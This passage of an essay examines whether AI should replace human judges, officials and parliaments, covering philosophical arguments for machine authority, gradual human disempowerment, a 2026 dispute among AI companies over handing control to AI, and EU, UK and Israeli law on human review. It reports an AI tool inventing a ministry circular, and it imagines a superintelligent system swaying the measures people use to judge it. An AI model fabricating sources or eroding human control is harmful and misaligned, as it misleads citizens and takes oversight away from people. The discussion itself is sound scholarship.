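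Still, Volokh, Sunstein and Huq are right to put the burden on defenders of human decisions, who have to say how many extra errors an exchange of reasons is worth, as they do with wrongly stopped benefits. Tasioulas accepts that better results could outweigh the values he describes, and that the answer may differ between kinds of case. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas* (2024), Stern, an Australian appeal judge, reports a strong belief in most countries that AI should not replace judges, "at least for the present". Like Weizenbaum's "now", that qualification leaves open whether AI should replace them later. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI judging to change what lawyers and the public want from courts, so the belief may not last even if the reasons for it are good.

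### What people find fair

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) ran two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of human and machine proceedings. According to NCSC (2023), the research center of the US state courts, the cases in the first experiment were a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter, and the party always lost. Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, but the gap shrank when the machine gave the party a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret.

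Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added a third option, in which a human looked at an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Human involvement closed the fairness gap, even when the human barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely for white and conservative participants but only partly for some others.

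Governments have good reason to care about such ratings, because people more readily obey procedures they think fair. But the 2026 result suggests that the ratings are a poor measure of what a court owes a defendant. Participants were satisfied with a judge who glanced at the screen and signed, though such a judge has hardly exchanged reasons with the defendant or considered mercy. They were also judging imaginary cases, with nobody's freedom at stake. And people can be content with procedures that wrong someone, as many once were with all-male juries.

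Defendants' own preferences deserve more weight. Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who reports that the offenders she works with would rather have a human judge, even knowing that the human might make more mistakes. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas thinks they have noticed something real.

If defendants have a right to a human judge, and that right belongs to them rather than to the public, they should presumably be able to waive it. A defendant who trusts a sentencing program more could ask for it, much as defendants in many American courts may give up their right to a jury. But the choice would have to be real. If the program could sentence defendants tomorrow and they had to spend eight months in jail waiting for a judge, most would choose the program to avoid the wait.

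## Self-government when a machine might govern better

A parliament that handed its budget to a machine would be choosing for every citizen, including those who wanted to keep the decision, whereas a defendant who gives up his right to a human judge chooses only for himself. Many supporters of democracy think that a people is entitled to govern itself even if someone else would do it better. Henry Campbell-Bannerman, soon to be British prime minister, said in a 1905 speech on Ireland that good government could never be a substitute for government by the people themselves.

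It was easy to agree with him when the alternative was an empire that exaggerated how well it governed, but a machine might really govern better. Suppose that a machine's budget would save several hundred more hospital patients a year than parliament's, with the same money and no loss elsewhere.

### The expert ruler

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that cities will have no rest from their troubles until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. He holds that ruling well takes knowledge of the good, which only a few people can gain, at about fifty, after decades of training. These rulers may not own gold or private houses, so that they aren't tempted to rule for their own benefit. The visitor in the *Statesman* adds that their subjects' consent doesn't matter, since a doctor who cures us against our will is still a doctor.

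One common reply is that no such rulers exist. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that people could hardly ever have the knowledge and virtue that these "guardians" would need. Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that a superintelligent system might appear to have the knowledge, and we would then have to ask whether Dahl objected to all guardians or only to human ones. A machine also has no obvious motive to enrich itself. Anyone who wants to keep government in human hands therefore needs an answer to Plato that doesn't depend on the faults of human experts.

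### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued more carefully in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally justified if its subjects act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. For example, a citizen ought to pay her fair share toward hospitals, but she can't calculate it and doesn't know what others will pay. If the tax office's figure is closer to her fair share than her own guess, she should pay that figure. Raz added that the figure should replace her guess, because mixing the two would bring back the errors that the tax office helps her avoid.

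Nothing in this account restricts authority to human beings. Applied to the budget, it gives an argument for the machine.

1. Citizens already have reasons to support good hospitals, good schools and a fair division of the cost.
2. They would act on those reasons better by accepting the machine's budget than by accepting one that they or their representatives worked out.
3. On this matter, it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.
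4. Therefore the machine's budget binds them.

The third premise reflects a condition that Raz stated in a 2006 essay. A matchmaker might choose a better husband for a woman than she would, but most people think she should choose anyway. The father in the care case could say the same about where he lives. A voter can't easily say it about the budget, because even now she has only one vote among millions. She would have to show that deciding with other citizens matters in the same way as running her own life. Raz offers little support for this, since he valued democracy mainly for the government it produces.

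Raz's other limits would restrict a machine more. He thought authority could vary by person and by subject, so that a government's rules on drug safety might not bind an expert pharmacologist who knows more than the officials do. A machine could likewise have authority over hospital spending and none over war. He also held that people must be able to know that an authority meets the test, because otherwise they could obey the right one only by luck.

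Rost argues that this last requirement becomes harder to meet as the gap in ability grows. Outsiders can evaluate a central bank because inflation figures are public and other economists understand its job. A far more capable system might change so much that nobody could say how things would have gone without it. It could also predict and influence the measures people would use to judge it. People might look for better measures, but perhaps only the system could determine whether those captured what people care about.

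This is probably too pessimistic about ordinary results. A patient needs no medical training to notice that he still can't walk. Raz himself pointed out that we can sometimes spot a clear mistake in a long sum without redoing it, for instance when exactly one of the numbers is a fraction but the total is a whole number. But if a machine closed a rural school to keep a city ward open, people couldn't spot a mistake that way, and there may not be one. On Raz's view, a good enough machine could have authority over matters where people can check its record, such as forecasting tax revenue. Its authority over the political choices in a budget would be harder to justify.

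### Being right and being in charge

David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), divided the case for expert rule into three claims: some political decisions are better than others by a standard that doesn't depend on who makes them, some people know that standard better than others, and those people should therefore rule. Estlund was willing to grant the first two but denied that the third follows, arguing that being correct doesn't in itself give an expert authority over others.

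In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt give the example of a friend who spends impulsively. You may be a much better investor than she is, but that doesn't entitle you to manage her money. Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may decide from questions about how the power is used and for what ends. Accuracy and fairness concern how a machine decides, so neither can show that it was entitled to decide.

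The example is less decisive for a budget. The friend has an obvious claim to decide about her own money, but no single person has that claim to the hospital budget, which somebody has to settle for everyone. Like Aristotle's point about household managers, the example shows that skill isn't enough, but it doesn't show that parliament has a better claim.

Estlund therefore adds the requirement that nobody may rule others unless the justification for their authority is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by human experts fails this test because reasonable people will dispute who the experts are, and may suspect that any group of educated people shares unnoticed biases. A machine avoids part of this problem, since it doesn't raise one group of citizens above the rest. But reasonable people could still deny that it knows what is just, and better hospital survival rates wouldn't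 prove them wrong.

The quality of decisions still matters in Estlund's theory. If only fairness mattered, he argues, citizens could settle everything by tossing a coin. He wants a procedure that everyone could reasonably accept and that also tends to make good decisions. If everyone could reasonably accept rule by the machine, his theory might support it.

He also allows that people can come under an authority they have refused. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured, and he refuses. Estlund thinks her orders still bind him because it was wrong of him to refuse. A supporter of the machine could argue that it is just as wrong to refuse a budget that saves several hundred lives. This argument is serious, but the crash is an unusual case. The passenger has no time to discuss alternatives, and the flight attendant's authority ends when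 the ambulances arrive, whereas budgets must be set every year.

### Ruled by a superior

Other philosophers think rule by experts is wrong because it makes some people the superiors of others. If citizens disagree about the budget and one of them always has the final word, she stands above the rest, however wise she is. Thomas Christiano, Daniel Viehoff and Niko Kolodny have all defended democracy on egalitarian grounds of this kind. The republican philosopher Philip Pettit makes the related argument that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because he depends on the master staying kind.

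It is uncertain whether a machine can be anyone's superior in this sense. If it is only a device, citizens who follow its budget may be no more inferior to it than farmers are to the rain. Sparks and Jayaram suggested that these citizens might even be more equal to one another. However, the people who control the machine's instructions could still be everyone's superiors.

If the machine counts as someone, the complaint applies directly, but a supporter of machine rule can deny that we are its equals. They can argue that parents rule small children because they understand much more, and that a superintelligent system might understand much more than any adult. But political equality has never depended on equal intelligence, and we don't give clever citizens extra votes. Parents also have authority because children can't yet run their own lives. That authority ends when the children can, and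 adults don't lose this ability when something cleverer arrives.

Equality alone can't settle the matter, because citizens ruled by a machine might all have the same influence over the budget, namely none. That arrangement is equal, as is Estlund's coin toss. The objection must be that each person is entitled to a share in governing, not just to one as large as her neighbor's. Rost argues similarly from Pettit's theory that even a perfectly benevolent system would dominate people who had no effective way to challenge and direct it.

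An entitlement of this kind can justify accepting some harm, but it has limits. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that good ends can sometimes make it permissible to use power that nobody had a right to. They note that South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate but could still permissibly enforce the law against murder. If parliament's budgets were leading to famine, a machine might be justified in the same way in using such power to prevent it, at least until the famine was over. The case is harder when several hundred lives a year are at stake. Democracies already accept some avoidable deaths when they let voters choose lower taxes over better hospitals, but many people would find that hard to defend to a patient's family.

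### Decisions that citizens cannot follow

Danaher adapted Estlund's argument to software in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). He worried less about secret data collection than about systems whose reasoning people can't follow.

1. A public procedure for making decisions is legitimate only if people can take a meaningful part in it and understand it.
2. Complex algorithms increasingly work in ways that few people, or none, can follow or influence.
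3. Relying on them more therefore threatens the legitimacy of government, even if their decisions are good.

Danaher thought that rejecting such systems would mean losing real benefits, and he doubted that the usual remedies would be enough. Officials could review the results, but they wouldn't understand what they were reviewing. People could try to enhance their own minds or partner with the software, but they might not keep up with it.

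Some people understand parts of today's budget, though a skeptic can reply that hardly anyone understands all of it. A journalist can study the hospital figures, explain them to readers and make the minister defend them. Rost makes the same point about a judge's 200-page opinion, which a diligent reader can follow because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. Rost calls a system opaque if we lack the tools to see how it reasons, a problem better research might solve, and incomprehensible if we could see every step and still not follow it.

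According to Rost, a superintelligent system that had to reason in ways we can follow would lose the advantage that made it attractive. That isn't always true, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A machine might design an ambulance timetable by methods nobody understands, and a manager could still confirm that every village has cover. But nobody can check in this way whether hospitals deserve more money than schools.

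Citizens could demand a justification for the machine's budget in terms they all accept. John Rawls called such justifications public reasons. They appeal to widely shared ideas, such as equal basic rights and uncontroversial science, rather than to one group's religion or philosophy. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public reason can't settle most questions about automated systems. Rawls meant it mainly for the basic terms of a constitution, where agreement is easier to find. But a court that uses a program to predict reoffending may jail fewer harmless people while releasing more people who are dangerous. Reasonable people disagree about how to balance these outcomes, partly because they disagree about what prison does to families and jobs.

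They allow exceptions for systems that have become part of society's basic structure, and for systems that affect only a fairly uniform group, such as members of one profession, who may share enough beliefs to agree. Most details of a national budget don't fall under the first exception. Public reason could rule out a budget that paid only for one religion's schools, but many other budgets would remain acceptable. There is therefore no single budget required by public reason that a machine could calculate to spare citizens the argument.

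### May parliament vote to hand it over?

Suppose parliament votes by a large majority to let the machine set every future budget. Supporters can say that the citizens chose this, as they can of a program adopted by statute.

The vote to hand over the budget doesn't mean that each citizen has consented. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* sets out the usual conditions for consent, which are that it must be informed and that people must have a reasonable alternative. Few citizens could learn enough about the machine, and someone who opposed it couldn't get a different budget without emigrating. But parliament's own budget fails this standard too, since people who voted for the losing side never agreed to it. Stone and Mittelstadt are therefore more hopeful about democratic authorization, which requires equal influence over the decision instead of everyone's agreement. The vote meets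 that requirement, but the budgets that follow meet it only if citizens can still change or end the arrangement.

John Locke thought that a legislature couldn't transfer its power to make laws, because the people had only delegated it. A referendum would meet Locke's objection but not that of Cordelli, who denies that even a whole people may give away its capacity to govern itself. Neither argument rules out every kind of delegation. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and few citizens think they have lost self-government as a result. Politicians can usually set the bank's goal, question its governor and change the law.

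A revocable arrangement for the budget would need similar safeguards. Rost describes a hypothetical arrangement in which a superintelligent system has authority over a limited subject, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate ends unless they renew it. Rost finds that even with these safeguards and a system that tries to do its job faithfully, the arrangement has structural failures on four of six tests taken from theories of government. Better design might solve two of these problems by keeping the mandate narrow and preventing one failure from bringing down everything else. Rost thinks the other two, that citizens can't understand the system's reasons and can't effectively control it, need new political theory. The standard is demanding, because failing one test is enough to reject an arrangement, and Rost admits that existing institutions don't fully meet all six.

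An irrevocable handover is much harder to defend. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that normally gives us a reason to respect his choices. A people that voted away all future votes would do something similar, and would also bind children who had no say. Constitutions also bind later generations, but most can be amended, and they still leave many decisions to voters.

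Raz's theory is the most favorable to machines, but it also counts against giving them power irrevocably. For Raz, authority lasts only as long as following it helps people act on their reasons. If the machine stopped helping them do that, it would lose its authority, but citizens would have no way to stop it. Ezra Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the Bulgarian translation of a New York Times essay, asks whether Americans would press a button that permanently made China far more powerful than the United States but also made Americans richer than ever. Readers might refuse because they distrust China's government, so the example doesn't isolate the value of self-rule, but that distrust is also a good reason to want to be able to reverse the decision.

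### When the power to revoke lapses

A right to take back the budget can become useless without anyone repealing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose influence over society even if no machine seizes power.

1. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
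2. AI could replace people in more and more of these roles, and competition rewards those who replace them.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. Losses in one area add to losses in another, as when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
5. People could therefore lose control permanently through many steps, each of which seemed sensible.

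OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus* is an essay by Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, and gives only his own views. He imagines a business whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates money better than people can. If human managers only slow the AI down, the owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened across the economy, people would lose control of commerce without anyone deciding that they should.

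The same could happen with the budget. In the first year, treasury officials check the machine's figures and parliament changes a few of them. After ten years most of those officials have retired, and nobody has trained replacements. Lenders charge the government more whenever members of parliament threaten to reject the machine's plan, so they stop threatening. Parliament could still legally take the budget back, but it has nobody left who could write one. Stone and Mittelstadt mention another obstacle, which is that people become less willing to ask whether an institution should have its power as it becomes part of daily life.

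Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about what could happen rather than measuring what has happened. The third step may be the weakest. Many countries look after retired and severely disabled people without needing their work, partly because others care about them and can vote. AI might also help citizens follow what their governments do. But states that rely on oil revenue have often been less answerable to their citizens than states that depend on taxes, which is some reason to take the third step seriously.

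This changes what a vote on the budget would have to include. Renewal every five years means little if refusing is impossible in practice, so Parliament would also need staff who could do the work and had done it recently. That costs money and gives up part of the machine's advantage. Like Yao's worry about lost skills, the need to be able to refuse is an instrumental reason to keep people in practice.

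### The dispute of November 2026

These questions became a public quarrel among AI companies on November 25, 2026, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). The article cited unnamed sources who said a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. People familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees, not an official policy. A spokesperson replied that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

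The article also quoted Amodei's earlier remarks, including his statement in February about "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he suggested one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using criteria derived from human values. Mills added that Amodei had also spoken of many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

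Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit reproduced. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that turning over governance to AI was a terrible idea. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but thought that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Axios stood by its report.

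Amodei's argument is intrinsic, and close to Estlund's. But the case against autocrats does not quite apply "word for word" to machines. Part of that case is that autocrats rule for their own benefit and place themselves above other people, and a machine might do neither. Citizens would still have no share in governing and no way to remove their ruler. That is enough for Amodei's conclusion if citizens are entitled to share in governing and to be able to remove their ruler, which Plato would have denied.

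Amodei also separated governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that automating such tasks could save many lives, but that society might want to slow automation where it would destroy many jobs, and to limit how far AI builds its own successors without human supervision. The distinction resembles the one between authority and tasks. But some specific tasks, such as stopping a family's benefit or dividing a budget, are also acts of government, and Amodei's post did not take up his earlier suggestion about AI systems that distribute resources. The distinction also does not address Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people could lose the power to govern by automating one task after another.

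Other executives had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay" with one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that losing all agency and control in exchange for curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch". Castro reports that Altman also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". All three men agree on the principle. Amodei accused unnamed chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, but that would not count against the principle even if it were true.

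Nash reports in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’* that Wang also found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. One can consistently think a handover would be wrong but is likely. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says people in the industry share the intuition that a handover is inevitable, but he doesn't say they agree it is good. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi thinks the proposed ways of keeping control are unstable or worse than a handover, and that the only other plan he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent systems.

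If a handover were inevitable, it would make little sense to say that we ought to prevent it. But much of the supposed inevitability comes from competition between companies, which governments can regulate if they agree to. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all. Societies don't usually vote on inventions before anyone makes them. But if thezvi is right that building superintelligence leads to a handover, the decision to build it is also a decision about who will govern. Citizens would then have the same claim to make that decision as they have to decide the budget, and they would have to make it before anyone builds the system.

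## When a decision counts as human

Altman, Amodei and Wang all say that people should stay in charge, but a person can be formally in charge of a decision and contribute almost nothing to it. For example, a program might recommend stopping a family's child benefit, and an official might approve after ten seconds. People who want to reserve decisions for humans therefore have to say what the human must do. Their answer also determines whether a machine may recommend a reserved decision or only supply information for it.

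### Knowing, choosing and forming a view

The arguments for human decisions point to three conditions. A benefits official makes a decision herself only if:

1. She knows the grounds. She can say which facts and which rule justify stopping the payments, and she knows enough about the program to judge how far to trust it.
2. She could decide otherwise. She has time to look into the case and authority to reject the recommendation, and rejecting it won't get her into trouble.
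3. She forms her own view. The program may influence her, but it doesn't settle which question she asks.

Someone who never knew the reasons for a decision can't answer for it, and approval that nobody could have refused is hardly a choice. Buchanan's competent manager, who understands the program and is willing to override it, could answer for a decision and would have a real choice in making it.

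The official's need to form her own view is less obvious. Suppose the program lists the two loans from the family's cousin under the heading "undeclared income". She opens the file, confirms both amounts and approves. She had the facts, an hour to spare and full authority, but the important question was whether a loan counts as income, and the program had already classified the loans that way before she saw them. Similarly, members of parliament who choose freely among three budgets that a machine wrote may never think of a fourth.

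This condition can't require the official to be free of influence, because forms, police reports and senior colleagues all shape how people see a case. A more reasonable test is whether she would have noticed if the program had put the wrong question to her, which makes the condition a matter of degree.

Counting how often an official disagrees with a program's recommendations won't show whether she reviews them carefully. If the program is as accurate as a good official, both careful and careless reviewers will approve nearly everything. An office could tell them apart by slipping in a few recommendations that it knows are wrong, as airports do when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

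Suppose the law requires an official to authorize every stopped payment. She sees a case number, a score of 83 out of 100 and the words "recommended action: suspend". The bank records are in another system, and she has sixty more cases before lunch. If she clicks "reject", she must write an explanation, and her manager gets a weekly list of rejections. She clicks "approve". A human has authorized the decision, as the law requires, but she doesn't know the grounds for it, had no real chance to decide otherwise and has formed no view about the family.

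### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Because of the word "solely", the family would lose this protection if the official's one click were enough to make the decision partly human.

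The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, faced a related problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her credit score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

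The judges held that calculating the score was itself the decision, because the score played "a determining role" in what the bank did. Otherwise SCHUFA could escape Article 22 by describing its score as preparation. OQ would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would deny having decided anything, and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so a bank employee wouldn't know the grounds for her own refusal.

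The Court rightly looked at what determined the outcome rather than who signed the letter. But it did not quantify how strongly someone must rely on a score, and its reasoning concerned one company that produced the score and another that acted on it. A benefits office might do both itself, though it would be odd if that exempted it from the rule.

Article 22 doesn't reserve decisions for people in the strict sense either. The Court called it a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody complains, but it has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a law may authorize. A parliament could therefore let a program stop benefits, provided the family could put its case, contest the result and get a person to intervene.

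The Court of Justice of the European Union said more about explanations after an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Sending him the algorithm isn't enough, though it may help to tell him how different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims trade secrets, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

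The word "actually" should rule out a persuasive justification that had nothing to do with how the score was produced. The right belongs to the person affected, but it could also help officials, because an office that must explain a score to a family has a reason not to buy a scoring system that its own staff can't explain.

Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under Article 22, almost 2 percent of its 2025 turnover, for automatically suspending drivers over low ratings or suspected fraud. Uber has appealed. No person had assessed those drivers, so the case didn't test whether a quick click of approval would have been enough. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says that a nominal review probably wouldn't be enough, and that the reviewer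 needs enough information and authority to depart from the recommendation.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which opposes the change, says the Commission wants to move away from the general ban. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop that change. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states agreed a negotiating position on the wider package in October, but that talks can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own. Article 22 was therefore still unchanged in late November 2026.

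### Permission with safeguards in Britain

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its general prohibition and narrow exceptions with a more permissive system of safeguards, in force since February 5, 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked* notes that the old restriction still applies to significant decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records. A program that stops a disability benefit would therefore face stricter rules than one that compares a family's deposits with an income limit.

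Under the safeguards listed in the British government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, organizations must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond and challenge the result, and let them obtain human intervention. Under the old rule, a person often had to decide before the payments stopped. Now a person may only have to be available afterwards, so the family has to realize that something is wrong and complain.

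These safeguards apply only if the decision lacked meaningful human involvement, so British law must also determine when a person has really made the decision. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* distinguishes a reviewer with discretion to alter the decision from one who rubber-stamps it. The official with sixty cases before lunch has that discretion but never uses it. The data protection regulator, the ICO, consulted on new guidance until May 29 and was due to publish the final version in the summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on November 13, still describes its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code isn't expected to take effect before 2027.

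### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of a "high-risk" system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits and being able to disregard, override or stop it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. National Law Review points out that a system can be high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

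The article also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Putting this in a law is sensible, although knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment adopted on June 29, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as machinery. Until the duties apply, a benefits office can use a system the article will cover without meeting its standard of oversight.

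### The circular that did not exist

A refusal letter can look like a human decision but contain reasons that no human considered. The Israeli Supreme Court's *Nevo Ben Cohen v. Ramat Gan Municipality* (2026) concerns a boy in special education whose separated parents share his care. His father asked the city for school transport from the father's home. In May 2025 the city refused, quoting several sections of a circular from the Education Ministry. The father's lawyer couldn't find the circular, and the ministry said it knew of no such document. law.co.il's *Israeli Supreme Court Imposes Duties on Organizations Using AI* (2026) explains that the city's education department had drafted the letter with an AI tool, which invented the circular.

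The city agreed to provide the transport after the father sued, so the Supreme Court had to decide only legal costs. When the court specifically asked about AI, the city's reply cited a real judgment for a ruling it didn't contain. On March 22, 2026, the court ordered the city to pay 30,000 shekels (about $9,600), according to Ravia and Hammer (2026) in *Israeli Supreme Court Punishes Municipality's Reckless Use of AI*.

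Justice Noam Sohlberg wrote that officials may use AI to help with a decision but must check both the decision and the reasons for it. If they rely on the tool blindly, he argued, they have in effect exercised no discretion, and the decision is arbitrary. He thought blind reliance was worse in a letter to a citizen than in court, because a lawyer or judge would probably notice an invented ruling, while a parent reading the letter at home probably wouldn't. People with the least knowledge and money would suffer most. But the Israeli Supreme Court expressly left open whether authorities could do without human involvement if AI became more reliable than professionals. That reservation, like Weizenbaum's "now", makes Sohlberg's requirement depend on the state of the technology.

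Justice Gila Kanfi-Steinitz agreed and added a point about authority. When the law gives a power to a particular public body, that body may get help in using it but may not pass it on without permission. In her view, relying on a tool that makes the choice, rather than one that assists as a calculator does, may amount to forbidden delegation. This objection applies even if the tool makes no mistakes, since an official may not hand her power to another person without permission either, however capable that person is. A legislature could remove the objection by authorizing the delegation, and Kanfi-Steinitz also thought better technology might one day make today's rules obsolete.

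It is hard to tell how much the machine decided in Ramat Gan. The city had already refused the father in 2023, because it thought the mother had custody, so officials may have wanted to refuse again and used the program to supply the reasons. In that case they reached the conclusion themselves, but they can't have known the grounds given in the letter, because the circular didn't exist.

### How well people check machines

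Kanfi-Steinitz relied partly on a 2022 review by the American researcher Ben Green, who examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the promise of a human check made it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems. Most of his evidence came from older tools such as risk scores.

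In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* that pooled 106 experiments, published from 2020 to mid-2023, comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks.

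| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

When people were better than the AI, working together usually helped, perhaps because they could tell when its advice was wrong. When the AI was better, people often overruled it when it was right. These experiments predate current models, but better models would probably produce more cases like the hotel reviews. If the person and the machine are equally good, review could still improve results, because each might catch the other's mistakes. This is an instrumental argument for review, and it weakens as the machine becomes better than the person.

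More recent research suggests that automation bias persists with chatbots. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions a Volvo experiment in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object. It also describes research from February 2026 by two academics at the Wharton business school, who coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's judgment as one's own. In their experiments, people answered trick reasoning questions, some with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. Accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Little was at stake in those questions, and an official may take more care over a family's rent money, but she will also see hundreds of files and may get tired.

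In *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 British policymakers, practitioners and charity staff between June and August 2025, mainly about services for children with special educational needs. Participants described the same tendency in their own offices, saying that colleagues trusted AI output too readily. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment and found that the summary was completely different from the original. If she had not read it, the person might have received the wrong care plan.

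Another participant said parents' biggest fear was that all the plans would start to look the same. That could happen even if someone checked every sentence in every plan and found it accurate. But the same participant pointed out that people can monitor bias in an AI tool and can't see the bias in a human's head. Seventeen interviews can't show how often any of this happens, and Lyu and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own contacts. But the social worker's story shows that a useful check requires something to compare the AI's output with. She could compare the summary with the original assessment, which an official who sees only a score can't do.

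### The moral crumple zone

If a reviewer misses an error, people may blame her for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 paper, which The Straits Times quotes, she wrote that the human in such a system may be the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". A moral crumple zone instead protects the system and its makers, at the expense of the person nearest the controls.

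One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots lost control of the plane. They made mistakes, but at high altitude they suddenly had to take over a job that automation normally did.

This is nearly the opposite of a responsibility gap, because the wrong person is blamed rather than no one. Participants in the British interviews described a "liability mismatch" between those who are formally responsible for AI and those who have the power to do anything about it. An official who must approve each case in a minute or two is an obvious candidate for such misplaced blame. If the family's story reaches the newspapers, the minister can point to the official and truthfully say that a person made the decision.

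The conditions for a human decision also help show when such blame is fair. Ramat Gan's lawyer suggested that interns had caused the mistakes in its court papers. Sohlberg rejected this and held that the lawyer who signs a document is responsible for it. That seems right, because a lawyer has the time, training and authority to look up a ruling before citing it. The official in the benefits office may have none of these.

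### What real review costs

Suppose the program flags 400 families a week. Before the office bought it, officials spent 45 minutes on each case, or 300 hours a week. If they now glance at each recommendation for three minutes, the work takes 20 hours. If they spend 30 minutes on each, reading the records and perhaps phoning the family, it takes 200 hours, and the office saves 100 hours a week instead of 280.

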